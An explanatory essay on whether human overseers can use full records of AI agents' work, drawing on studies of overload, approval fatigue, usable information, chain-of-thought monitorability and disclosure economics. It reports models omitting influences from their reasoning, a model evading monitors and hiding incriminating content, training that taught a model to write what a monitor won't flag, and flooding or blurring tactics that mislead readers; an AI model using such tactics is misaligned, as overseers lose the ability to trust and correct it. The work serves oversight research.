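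Distraction of this kind cannot explain Tsai and colleagues' football result, because their experts never learned the names. An editor could protect the betting fans by deleting the line with the names from each page, but would have to shorten the whole file to help the football experts.

An agent's transcript could cause both problems. It is long, and it puts the agent's fluent reasoning next to terse tool results, which may be better evidence but are less pleasant to read. A separate experiment would have to test whether the reasoning distracts overseers the way team names distracted fans.

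*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports the closest experiments to AI oversight. Across several experiments, several thousand participants saw descriptions of apartments and a model's price predictions, then gave their own estimates. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed how it calculated the price, while others saw only its output. When the model made a sizable mistake, the participants who could see the calculation were less likely to correct it, although one would expect them to be better at catching errors.

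The researchers suspected information overload. The model made large errors on apartments with unusual features, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms. Most people would find that combination odd if they noticed it, but participants with the clear model also had the calculation to look at and might miss it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by pointing out the unusual features to some participants. Among those who got no such help, the clear model again led to fewer corrections.

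They then reanalyzed their first two experiments. The participants who had received the most information, a clear model that used eight features of each apartment, were the least able to anticipate the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them, and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Everything in the clear model's display was relevant to how the model worked, so this finding concerns volume and complexity. But the display was of little use for spotting an odd apartment. An overseer who has to judge one action and gets the agent's full chain of thought is in a similar position, because reading how the agent arrived at the action may distract her from the action itself.

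### What developers read when an agent writes the code

Software developers were among the first people to oversee AI agents in their daily work, and they can usually open the full record of an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do, so the company's habits may have shaped the results.

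Most of these developers never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. They had some reason not to read closely, because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. They put more effort into agreeing on a plan beforehand and checking the code afterwards.

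When developers checked the agent's work, they looked for things quicker to read than the code. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others relied on tests, and one thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Developers also skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed.

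These shortcuts save time, but each depends on something the developer has not checked. Agents sometimes depart from their plans. Tests find only the faults someone thought to test for, and in the approach one developer described, the agent also ran the tests and showed him the results. The official with the two-page brief has the same problem, although the developers could open the underlying code at any time.

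Rational inattention predicts that people read more carefully when more is at stake, and the interviews are broadly consistent with this. Developers adding features to large existing systems checked the agent's code closely, in one case more strictly than a colleague's. Another developer, who worked on what he called serious software, said, "I read every single line." He said colleagues who had to make decisions about the system would rely on him to know how the code worked. For prototypes, where failures matter less, developers gave agents a lot of freedom.

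The prediction fails when the material is unfamiliar. Code in an unfamiliar language or library takes more effort to read, so the theory can explain why developers read less of it. But developers who know they have checked little should also be more cautious about accepting the code, yet some simply trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said that he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

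Reviewing also gets harder as an agent does more of the work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when they had not written it. One spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. When asked to fix a fault, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again. A record may therefore become out of date each time an overseer acts on it.

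These findings come from developers' descriptions of their own habits. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors developers missed by taking the shortcuts, and people who delegate longer tasks would have much more to review.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they take certain actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who get many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the literature calls "approval fatigue". Each request also interrupts the user, who is usually trying to get their own work done.

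Approval fatigue, unlike the overload in the apartment experiments, comes from the number of requests and how rarely one should be refused. A request to run one command may be only a line long and easy to understand. But if 1 request in 500 is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and gets almost no practice in spotting harmful requests.

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading, because careful users of a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything. A better test would slip in some harmful requests and record what share of them users refuse, and whether that share falls by the end of the day.

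Mitchell and colleagues think the damage can outlast temporary fatigue. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging. If they are right, overseers may become worse at judging an AI's work as they are given more of it to approve.

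### What time and better displays can do

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve psychologists and computer science students with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises. Each exercise had 41 student answers, so they had less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started to grade every answer themselves to compare their marks with the AI's, but the time limit forced a change of method. Afterwards, all four groups said this was not achievable in the time they had.

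They then proposed to check only some of the answers, but disagreed on which. All the groups wanted to look at extreme cases, such as tests with full marks or none, because they expected the AI to do worse there. One group wanted to find students who had failed because the AI had marked them too harshly. Checking these cases is most likely to change something important. But every group also discussed the goal of finishing fast and having fun, and two pursued it by choosing the answers that were easiest to check. They would get through more answers in 20 minutes this way, but might leave the difficult ones to the AI.

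In a second session, the participants designed displays that would make the job easier. They wanted to sort and filter the answers, see which passages a mark was based on, and know how confident the AI was. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, to make clear that their job was to oversee the grading, not redo it. One participant had slipped back into old grading habits because of how the answers were formatted. Some groups added reminders to take a break or stop after a certain time.

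Mitchell and colleagues also propose changing how the work is organised. Employers could rotate overseers before their attention fades and train them to recognise fatigue, while developers could build pauses into an agent's work at the points where careful thought matters most. This would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The participants drew the displays on paper, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether the displays would help anyone find more errors.

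Confidence scores can misdirect an overseer's attention. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least sure of, since a human would be most useful there. This works if the AI is unsure when it is wrong. However, a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time and sounded very confident anyway, so he couldn't tell when it happened. An overseer who started with the least confident answers would reach errors of that kind last, if at all.

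## Reading raw evidence without the training to interpret it

The official may be unable to interpret the voltages and error codes in the forty pages on the backup. Extra time would help her only if she spent it learning what the codes mean.

### Information that a given reader can use

Mutual information cannot describe an untrained reader's problem, because it measures information for a reader who can carry out any calculation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages in code. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, even though nobody else can learn anything from them. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that depends on the reader, which they call V-information.

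V is the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule takes the data, or no data at all, and gives a probability for every possible answer to a question Y. The penalty for a rule is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so a rule that gave the truth a 50% chance has a penalty of one bit, and a rule that was certain and right has none. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve with the data X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without them. The usable information is the difference:

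I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The formula measures how much better the reader's best rule predicts the answer when she has the data than when she doesn't. If V contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information.

The two measures can differ, as a scrambled log shows. Suppose the backup held in half of the tests and failed in the other half. For each test, the software tosses a coin, then writes H for held or F for failed, swapping the letters if the coin landed heads. A second column, the key, records the toss. Anyone who combines the columns can recover every result, so the log contains one full bit of information about each test.

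The official doesn't know to combine the columns, so she considers each one separately. An F is as likely after a success as after a failure, and the coin tosses are unrelated to the backup. Her best estimate is therefore 50% every time, with or without the log. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0, and studying the log for a year by the same rules wouldn't increase it.

Then an engineer combines the columns and writes "held" or "failed" beside each test. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, although the engineer has added no facts. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, which limits only the information the data contain. Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a widely used encryption method, where decrypting a message increases its usable information from almost nothing.

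By this measure, even a flawed interpreter can be better than the raw record. If the engineer's column is wrong at random for one test in ten, it contains about 0.53 bits per test, roughly half of what the log contains. But the official can use all of the information in the column and none of the information in the log, so she has good reason to prefer the column, even though she cannot tell which entries are wrong.

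The definition generously assumes that the reader can always ignore data that don't help her, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative in a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains in restating the theory. If the official thought a failure had a 50% chance, and a misleading page lowered her estimate to 20% when the backup had in fact failed, the page was worth log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.3 bits. The horse-race handicappers became less consistent with more facts, which suggests that people don't reliably ignore what they can't use.

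### The effort of learning to read

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that V-information limits the time a reader needs to use a rule but not the time she needs to find it. In the scrambled log, she can combine the two columns in a second once someone has explained them, but she might take much longer to work out from the log alone that they belong together.

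Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), puts one time limit on both. It starts from the shortest description of the data X in two parts: a program P that captures the patterns, and the details the program fails to predict. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. If P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

then its length |P*| is the epiplexity, and the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a reader with this much computing time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to her.

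A file of randomly generated passwords has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because it contains plenty of detail and no patterns. A file that repeats 01 has little of either. The time limit matters for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string. If the seed has 100 bits, the string contains at most 100 bits of information in the ordinary sense, however long it is. But a reader with limited time and no seed would see almost nothing but noise.

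Limited readers may also need concepts that an unlimited reader could do without. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by applying the rules to every cell. A limited observer does better by learning to recognise and follow groups of cells that move across the grid as units. Similarly, an engineer reading the backup logs recognises a failed switchover where the official sees thirty voltages.

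Epiplexity measures all the structure in the data, including structure irrelevant to the decision, so V-information is the better guide to how much the official can learn about the backup from a record. Finzi and colleagues also estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, and a person's skill can't be inferred from such an estimate. But their objection applies to any plan for raw access. A budget that covers the hours of reading the record but not the months of learning to read it will overstate what overseers gain.

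### Documents, activations and written reasoning

Someone overseeing an AI might receive three kinds of material. The easiest to interpret is source documents, such as contracts, emails and test reports. People wrote these for other people, and someone in the same trade can usually explain them. The official can read a supplier's letter herself, and she can hire an engineer with no connection to the AI to explain the test report.

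Activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text, are the hardest raw evidence to read. A network with 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers produces about 655,000 of them for every word or fragment of a word. Nobody can read these unaided, including the people who built the network, so giving the official only the activations would not help her. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the model is writing something false. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a linear probe extracts the information usable by a reader limited to linear rules. The official can understand the probe's result, but she has to trust whoever chose and labelled the examples it learned from.

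Chains of thought look as easy to read as documents because they are in ordinary language. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people understand them. Two open models solved simple school maths problems. The researchers then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty graduates answered 50 questions each, picking which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on.

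Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People did no better on questions they spent longer on, and a background in science or technology did not help. A majority vote did not help much either. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority was right 40% of the time.

One question, about a runner doing 60-metre sprints, shows why the task was hard. The later sentence said that each sprint was 60 metres. An earlier sentence that gave the distance seemed an obvious influence on it, but deleting that sentence made no difference, while deleting a remark about breaking the problem down step by step did.

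The test is somewhat unfair to the participants because the distance was also in the original problem. When the sentence was removed, the model could look the distance up there, even if it would normally have used the sentence. Overseers also often have a simpler question to answer, such as whether the agent wrote that it planned to switch off a safety check. Levy and colleagues' result gives good reason to doubt that people can explain from the text why a model did what it did, but little reason to doubt that they can spot a plan stated outright.

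### Whether written reasoning still shows what a model did

Even a perfect reader will miss anything important that the chain of thought leaves out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that AI systems that reason in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile.

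Some of the evidence that models' explanations omit what influenced their answers comes from an April 2025 Anthropic experiment. The researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Exame also reports a July 2026 reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

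A model's written steps can also have little effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models for whether their answers depended on individual steps. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), the figure was 74 to 88% on five of six tasks. These results come from a single preprint, and a model may not need written steps for an easy task. Still, two chains of thought that look equally sensible to the official could differ greatly in how much they affected the answer.

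In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this difficulty as reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it. But on September 3 the company released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that it was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI added that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall, and that the findings came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring.

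Monitorability also fell in tests without such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra carried out tasks and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects a behavior that occurred with how often it correctly reports that the behavior did not occur, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every case.

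Most of the decline came from chains of thought that were shorter, less informative or nearly empty. Among longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two sets of tests, where a planted change shifted Astra's answers but Astra gave a seemingly unrelated reason in its chain of thought. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in one test this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily.

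These failures need different remedies. If the evidence isn't in the text, a more skilled reader won't find it, and the overseer has to look at actions or activations. If the text gives a plausible but misleading reason, a skilled reader might still catch it by comparing it with something else. OpenAI's scores measure what an AI monitor could extract from the text. By the logic of V-information, a human overseer with the same text would extract a different amount, which the system card doesn't measure.

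Access to the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when given the actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. They conflict with the general pattern in OpenAI's tests, where monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than those given only actions.

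OpenAI expects the trend to continue, and its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. The paper studies two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better basic text prediction and some design changes increase the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect proxies.

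Astra's design had already raised a related concern. It uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought.

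Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reward uses mutual information, which by itself would rate a coded message as highly as a plain one. The improved results with monitors suggest that the text stayed readable at least to those monitors, but they don't show whether officials could read it.

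### Leaders who asked for the originals

Political leaders faced the same choice long before AI. In August 1940 Winston Churchill told his staff that he did not want the intelligence authorities to sift and digest reports for him. His aide Desmond Morton was to see everything and pass on the important items in their original form. That September, Churchill asked for a daily delivery of all the decrypted Enigma messages, the coded radio traffic of the German armed forces. There were soon far too many, and Stewart Menzies, the head of the secret service, chose which ones Churchill saw.

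Churchill's best-known success with this material came in March 1941. In his memoir *The Grand Alliance* (1950), he recalls reading that Germany had started moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland when Yugoslavia seemed to have submitted, then reversed the order after a coup in Belgrade. He concluded that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union, and says the official intelligence committee did not reach the same view until June. This is his own account, written after events had proved him right.

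Reading the originals helped Churchill less in North Africa. A decrypted report in May 1941 described Rommel's troops as exhausted and short of supplies. Churchill pressed General Wavell to attack, and the offensives of May and June failed. The message was genuine, but it contained no information about whether Wavell's own tanks and crews were ready. Historians still argue over whether Churchill misused such messages to harass his generals or was right to push commanders who were too cautious.

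Codebreakers and translators had to turn the raw evidence, which was meaningless strings of letters, into messages Churchill could read, much as the engineer unscrambled the log. Churchill bypassed the people who judged what the messages meant and relied instead on his own judgement and that of Morton and Menzies.

Before the Iraq war, American officials bypassed analysts and used less reliable evidence. In 2002 a small team under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, re-examined intelligence reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the agencies had discounted, then briefed senior White House officials. Its list of known contacts included an alleged meeting in Prague between a September 11 hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer, although the agencies doubted the meeting had happened. Seymour Hersh reported more broadly in *The Stovepipe* (2003) that officials had set up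 channels to take unvetted reports directly to top leaders.

The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that the team's work was lawful and authorised but inappropriate, because the team did not make clear to its audience how far the work departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising the CIA's work, as policy officials should, not producing their own intelligence. The effect of unreliable informants is also disputed. A presidential commission found in 2005 that sources connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, had minimal impact on the agencies' assessments, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2006 that false information from such sources had supported key assessments.

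The analysts' record weakens the case for leaving everything to them. The same commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, so Feith was right that officials should be able to challenge a consensus. But to do it well, his staff needed to know how far to trust each informant, and they could not learn that from the reports alone. Churchill needed this knowledge less, because German officers wrote the Enigma messages to one another without expecting him to read them. In this respect, a chain of thought written by a model that can recognise when it is being monitored is closer to an informant's report than to a decrypt.

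### Trusting someone who can read it

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts is unavoidable and often more rational than thinking for oneself. If the official has good reason to believe that an engineer has good reason to think the backup is unsafe, she has good reason to think so too, even if she can't understand the engineer's evidence. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone.

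Hardwig's argument leaves the official at risk if she picks the wrong engineer. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman examines how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts make against each other, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

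Track records help because some claims become easy to check later. A novice can't verify an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Similarly, the official can't evaluate an engineer's reading of the voltages, but she can find out whether the backups he approved last year worked.

Counting how many experts agree is riskier, because they may not have reached their conclusions independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fault, and the official asks a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. If the reviewer reports a fault, the probability rises to 80%. If a second, equally good reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion, it rises to about 94%, but if the second reviewer just copies the first, it stays at 80%. The AI Security Institute warned of a similar problem with AI monitors, because models from the same family may miss the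 same things.

In a later paper on what he called "cognitive islands", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objected that some subjects have no equivalent of the eclipse, a result that novices can check for themselves. Only someone with the relevant expertise can recognise good work in those subjects, so a novice who starts with the wrong advisers may never find out. A novice can check whether a backup works, but there may be no such test for whether a model has a hidden aim, since a model could behave well for years with or without one. Elizabeth Anderson had been more optimistic in a 2011 paper on how laypeople can judge scientific testimony. Using climate science as her main case, she argued that ordinary citizens can find out which scientists are qualified and whether they agree. That works where an established scientific community has reached a consensus, but researchers studying hidden aims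 in AI have not yet reached one.

Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) argues that making experts answer to non-experts can damage the experts' work, because many of their reasons make sense only to people with the same training. If an engineer must justify every decision to the official, he may deceive her by inventing simpler reasons that she will accept, or make worse decisions because he cannot explain the good ones to her. Nguyen grants that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he regards it as a trade-off and does not call for secrecy.

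One reply is that a company can disclose everything without explaining it to the official. It could keep the complete record and open it to other engineers, who would understand the real reasons. This answers much of Nguyen's worry, although people who know that others will inspect their notes may write them differently. Opening the record to engineers also brings back Goldman's problem, because the official must decide which of them to believe.

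AI training can produce something very similar to the invented reasons. One of the three test models that Bakker and Anwar repaired had become harder to monitor because its training penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged, so it learned to write what the monitor would not flag. For this reason, they designed their own reward to work without a monitor. OpenAI says it is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding concealment.

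## Hiding facts by disclosing everything

The official's logs are long because the tests took months, and hard to read because they consist of voltages and error codes. Someone who wants her to approve the plan could also make them long and hard to read on purpose. A full-disclosure rule would not stop him, because he would not have to omit or falsify any pages. One way to do this is flooding, which means disclosing so much that the reader will probably never reach the item that matters.

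### One decisive item among three hundred

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models a seller who must tell the truth and must reveal a fact that could lose him the sale. The buyer first looks over the topics the seller has raised and selects a few, then studies only those. At the start she doesn't know which topics matter, and finding out whether any one of them does takes some effort.

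Suppose the official has time to study three items about a plan, and the only one that matters is the test of its backup system. If the sender discloses just three items, including the test, she will read about it. If he discloses 300 and she picks three at random, she has a 1% chance of reading about it.

As before, she gains 10 by approving a safe plan and loses 30 by approving an unsafe one, but now 80% of plans are safe. If she learns nothing, she approves every plan, because doing so gains her 2 on average (8 − 6). With three items, she approves only the safe plans and gains 8 on average. With 300, she gains only 2.06, so the disclosure rule barely helps her.

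She could look through the titles first instead of picking at random. If each title she checks lowers her payoff by 0.1, finding the right one among 300 takes about 150 checks on average and lowers it by 15, which is more than the 6 she could gain. With 30 titles, the search would lower it by about 1.6 and be well worth doing. The sender therefore has to add filler only until searching is no longer worthwhile, which in this example happens at about 120 items. Persson proves more generally that as it gets easier for the seller to raise another topic, he raises a larger number of irrelevant ones, and the buyer's expected payoff falls.

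All this depends on what the official does when she has learned nothing. If only 70% of plans are safe, she refuses by default, so the sender needs her to find the backup test.

| Share of plans that are safe | Her decision if she learns nothing | Plans she approves with 3 items | Plans she approves with 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Approve | 80% | 99.8% |
| 70% | Refuse | 70% | 0.7% |

A sender who wants approvals floods her with information in the upper row and is as brief as possible in the lower one. Persson finds the same reversal, with a seller simplifying and trying hard to explain when the buyer needs convincing.

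This suggests a defence that needs no extra reading. The official could announce that she will refuse any plan unless she has seen its backup test result. The sender would then gain by putting that test on top, even when 80% of plans are safe. But he may not believe her. If he sends 300 items anyway, she is better off approving than refusing, since the average plan is worth 2 to her. The threat works only if something binds her to it, such as a written rule that she can't waive. She also has to know in advance which test to ask for, and buyers in Persson's model don't know this.

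### Making the plan itself harder to understand

A regulator could respond by controlling the format, for instance by requiring the important facts on one page in plain language. Persson's second result is that the seller can get around this by changing the product, which she calls complexification.

A landlord can charge one monthly rent or split the same amount into a lower rent and separate fees, such as for maintenance, parking and the laundry room. Suppose a tenant will pay at most 1,000 a month. If the landlord asks for 1,200, she refuses. If he asks for 700 plus ten fees of 50, and she only has time to look into three of the fees, she counts 850 and may sign. This can happen even if every fee is clearly and accurately labeled.

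Splitting the price makes the tenant miss more of the relevant items, and makes each item she does study too small to change her mind. A seller can also add items that partly cancel out, such as surcharges and discounts. In Persson's model, when adding parts costs almost nothing, the seller adds them without limit, and the buyer ends up with the same payoff as if she had no information.

Rules on format fail here because they govern the description, which is already correct and simple. Persson concludes that regulators may have to restrict the design of the product, which is much harder. She notes that American bankers strongly opposed government pressure for simpler credit cards.

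The plan for the power grid could change in the same way. One test shows whether a single large backup for the whole region works. But if a hundred small units share the job and depend on one another, the official can read three faultless one-page test reports and still not know whether the lights will stay on. There may be good engineering reasons for such a design, so she cannot treat it as evidence of bad faith. She could, however, ask for a single test of the whole system, so that one item would again give her the answer.

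### When honest detail favours the sender

Flooding works in Persson's model because irrelevant items distract the reader. In Bloedel and Segal's model, which measures attention by mutual information, irrelevant pages take none of the reader's attention. The sender therefore can't gain by adding them, though he can still gain by adding relevant detail.

A sender who shares the official's aims keeps his messages simple. Bloedel and Segal find that a sender with opposed aims may exploit the official's inattention by giving her detailed information about the cases where they disagree, again assuming that he fixes his disclosure rule in advance. An interpreter who always wants approval disagrees with the official about the bad plans.

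An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Half of all plans are good and worth 2 to the official, a quarter are slightly bad (−1), and a quarter are very bad (−5). Refusing is worth 0. Attention costs her 1 per nat, a unit of about 1.44 bits. In this kind of model, the chance that she approves a plan she has been told is worth x is

P·eˣ / (P·eˣ + 1 − P),

where P is the share of all plans she approves. If the interpreter labels plans only "good" or "bad", she approves 86% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones. If it also tells her how bad each plan is, she approves 89% of the good ones, 28% of the slightly bad ones and 1% of the very bad ones. Her approvals of bad plans rise from 4% to 14%, although she has received more information and all of it is true.

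This is because a plan labelled "bad" is worth −3 on average, so she takes care not to approve it by mistake. Plans worth −1 deserve less care, so she mistakenly approves more of them.

However, this does not leave the official worse off. Her average gain before counting effort is about 0.80 with two labels and 0.81 with three, because nearly all the additional mistakes are small. Blackwell's argument about garblings applies here too, because she could always ignore the difference between the two kinds of bad plan. Relevant detail of this kind is therefore less dangerous than filler, although Bloedel is right that it makes mistakes more likely.

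### The cases a persuader prefers to blur

An interpreter that can choose what to reveal has better options than hiding facts in detail. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) studies a sender who wants approval whatever the facts are. The reader decides how much effort to make, and more effort gives her a better chance of taking in his message. Only she knows how good her alternative is and how hard she finds the effort. The sender's best policy is to reveal the true quality when it is below some threshold, and otherwise to say only that it is above the threshold.

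Suppose plans score anywhere from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and the official wants to approve only plans that score at least 60. If the interpreter says nothing, she expects a score of 50 and refuses every plan. If it reports the exact score of any plan below 40 and calls the rest "acceptable", the acceptable plans average 70, so she approves them all. A third of them score below 60, and she approves those only because the interpreter gives them the same label as better plans.

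With a threshold of 20, even more plans would pass, since the acceptable ones would still average 60. But the official would gain nothing by reading the message, because approving such a group is worth no more to her than refusing it. If reading takes any effort, she will refuse everything without reading. The interpreter has to raise the threshold until reading the message is worth her effort.

Dall'Ara shows that, when attention costs are small, this argument still holds even if the sender does not know what the reader wants. The sender reveals less if reading is free than if it takes a little effort. These results require that readers' standards cluster around one level, with fewer and fewer readers towards either extreme. The result about free reading also assumes that all readers have the same attention cost and that this cost rises in proportion to their effort.

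A full-disclosure rule would forbid this policy, since the official could look up every exact score. This is an advantage over a brief, provided she can find the scores.

### Whether a flood gives itself away

A sensible official might become suspicious on receiving 300 items when three would do. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom used similar reasoning to argue that people should read silence as bad news. Suppose a seller knows his product's quality, a whole number from 1 to 10, and can prove it at no cost. A seller with a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 gains by proving his quality too. The same logic, which economists call unravelling, applies to 8, then 7, and so on until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking.

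If buyers treat complexity like silence, sellers with good news will disclose it as clearly as they can, and only those with the worst news will make it complicated. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Complex Disclosure* (2018) with 294 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the players and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose how many numbers to split it into, from 1 to 20. The computer then generated that many positive and negative whole numbers adding up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

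Senders used five or fewer numbers less than half the time, although unravelling predicts simple reports for every secret number above 1. When the secret number was 1 or 2, most senders used the maximum of 20 numbers. When it was 9 or 10, most sent it as a single number. For secret numbers from 3 to 8, they used 15 or more numbers about a third of the time, even in the second half of the session.

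The complicated reports helped the senders. Receivers guessed too high when the true number was low or in the middle, and they still did so in the second half, even though everyone played both roles and learned the true number and the length of the report after each round. Few overseers get such quick and complete feedback on their decisions.

After the game, Jin and colleagues asked the players about their beliefs and gave some of them a test in adding up 20 numbers. They classed 12.6% of players as naive because they overestimated the average secret number behind complex reports. A larger group, 33.8%, thought they had done better on the test than they had. A statistical model of the receivers that included only naivety did not reproduce the high guesses for middle numbers, but it did once the researchers added overconfidence.

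An overconfident receiver can be suspicious of long reports and still be misled by one. Suppose she hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7. Senders rarely hide a 7, so she should conclude that she has probably made a mistake, but if she trusts her arithmetic, she guesses 7. An official who skims the logs and finds nothing wrong must also judge how far to trust her own reading.

A related experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), let senders stay silent instead of making reports complex. Many receivers were again too trusting, but mainly when they did not get repeated feedback. Repeated feedback wasn't enough to correct this when reports were complex, so people may learn to distrust silence more easily than complexity. Adding up numbers for a few dollars is very different from reading technical logs, though. An experienced official might do better than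 the players, or worse if her expertise makes her overconfident.

Suspicion of long reports also works less well outside the laboratory. In the experiment, senders could always write a short report, so a long one was their choice. A rule that requires the whole record forces even senders with nothing to hide to make long disclosures. Persson's seller also doesn't know what the buyer will conclude from the decisive item, only that it might put her off. He floods her with information whether the news is good or bad, so she can't infer which it is from the amount he discloses.

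A flood may overwhelm a buyer even when no seller intends it. In another part of Persson's paper, many sellers compete for one buyer's attention. As it becomes easier to approach her, she first gains from having more offers, then loses as poor offers crowd out good ones, and finally stops sorting them. Complex disclosures don't always hide bad news, either. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* found that companies with very good news and companies with very bad news both published more complex disclosures than companies with middling news. An investor who treated complexity as a sign of bad news would sometimes turn down the best companies.

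### Bank fees and document dumps

American banks must disclose the fees on their current accounts. Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of accounts at the ten largest banks, in which the median disclosure document was 111 pages long. None of the banks gave the key information about fees on a single page. In 2011, *USA Today* reporters could not find four institutions' fee schedules with a search engine and had to phone or email for them. In Britain, the Office of Fair Trading warned in 2008 that credit card companies could create "noise" by making information longer and more complex, so that customers would struggle to see the real price.

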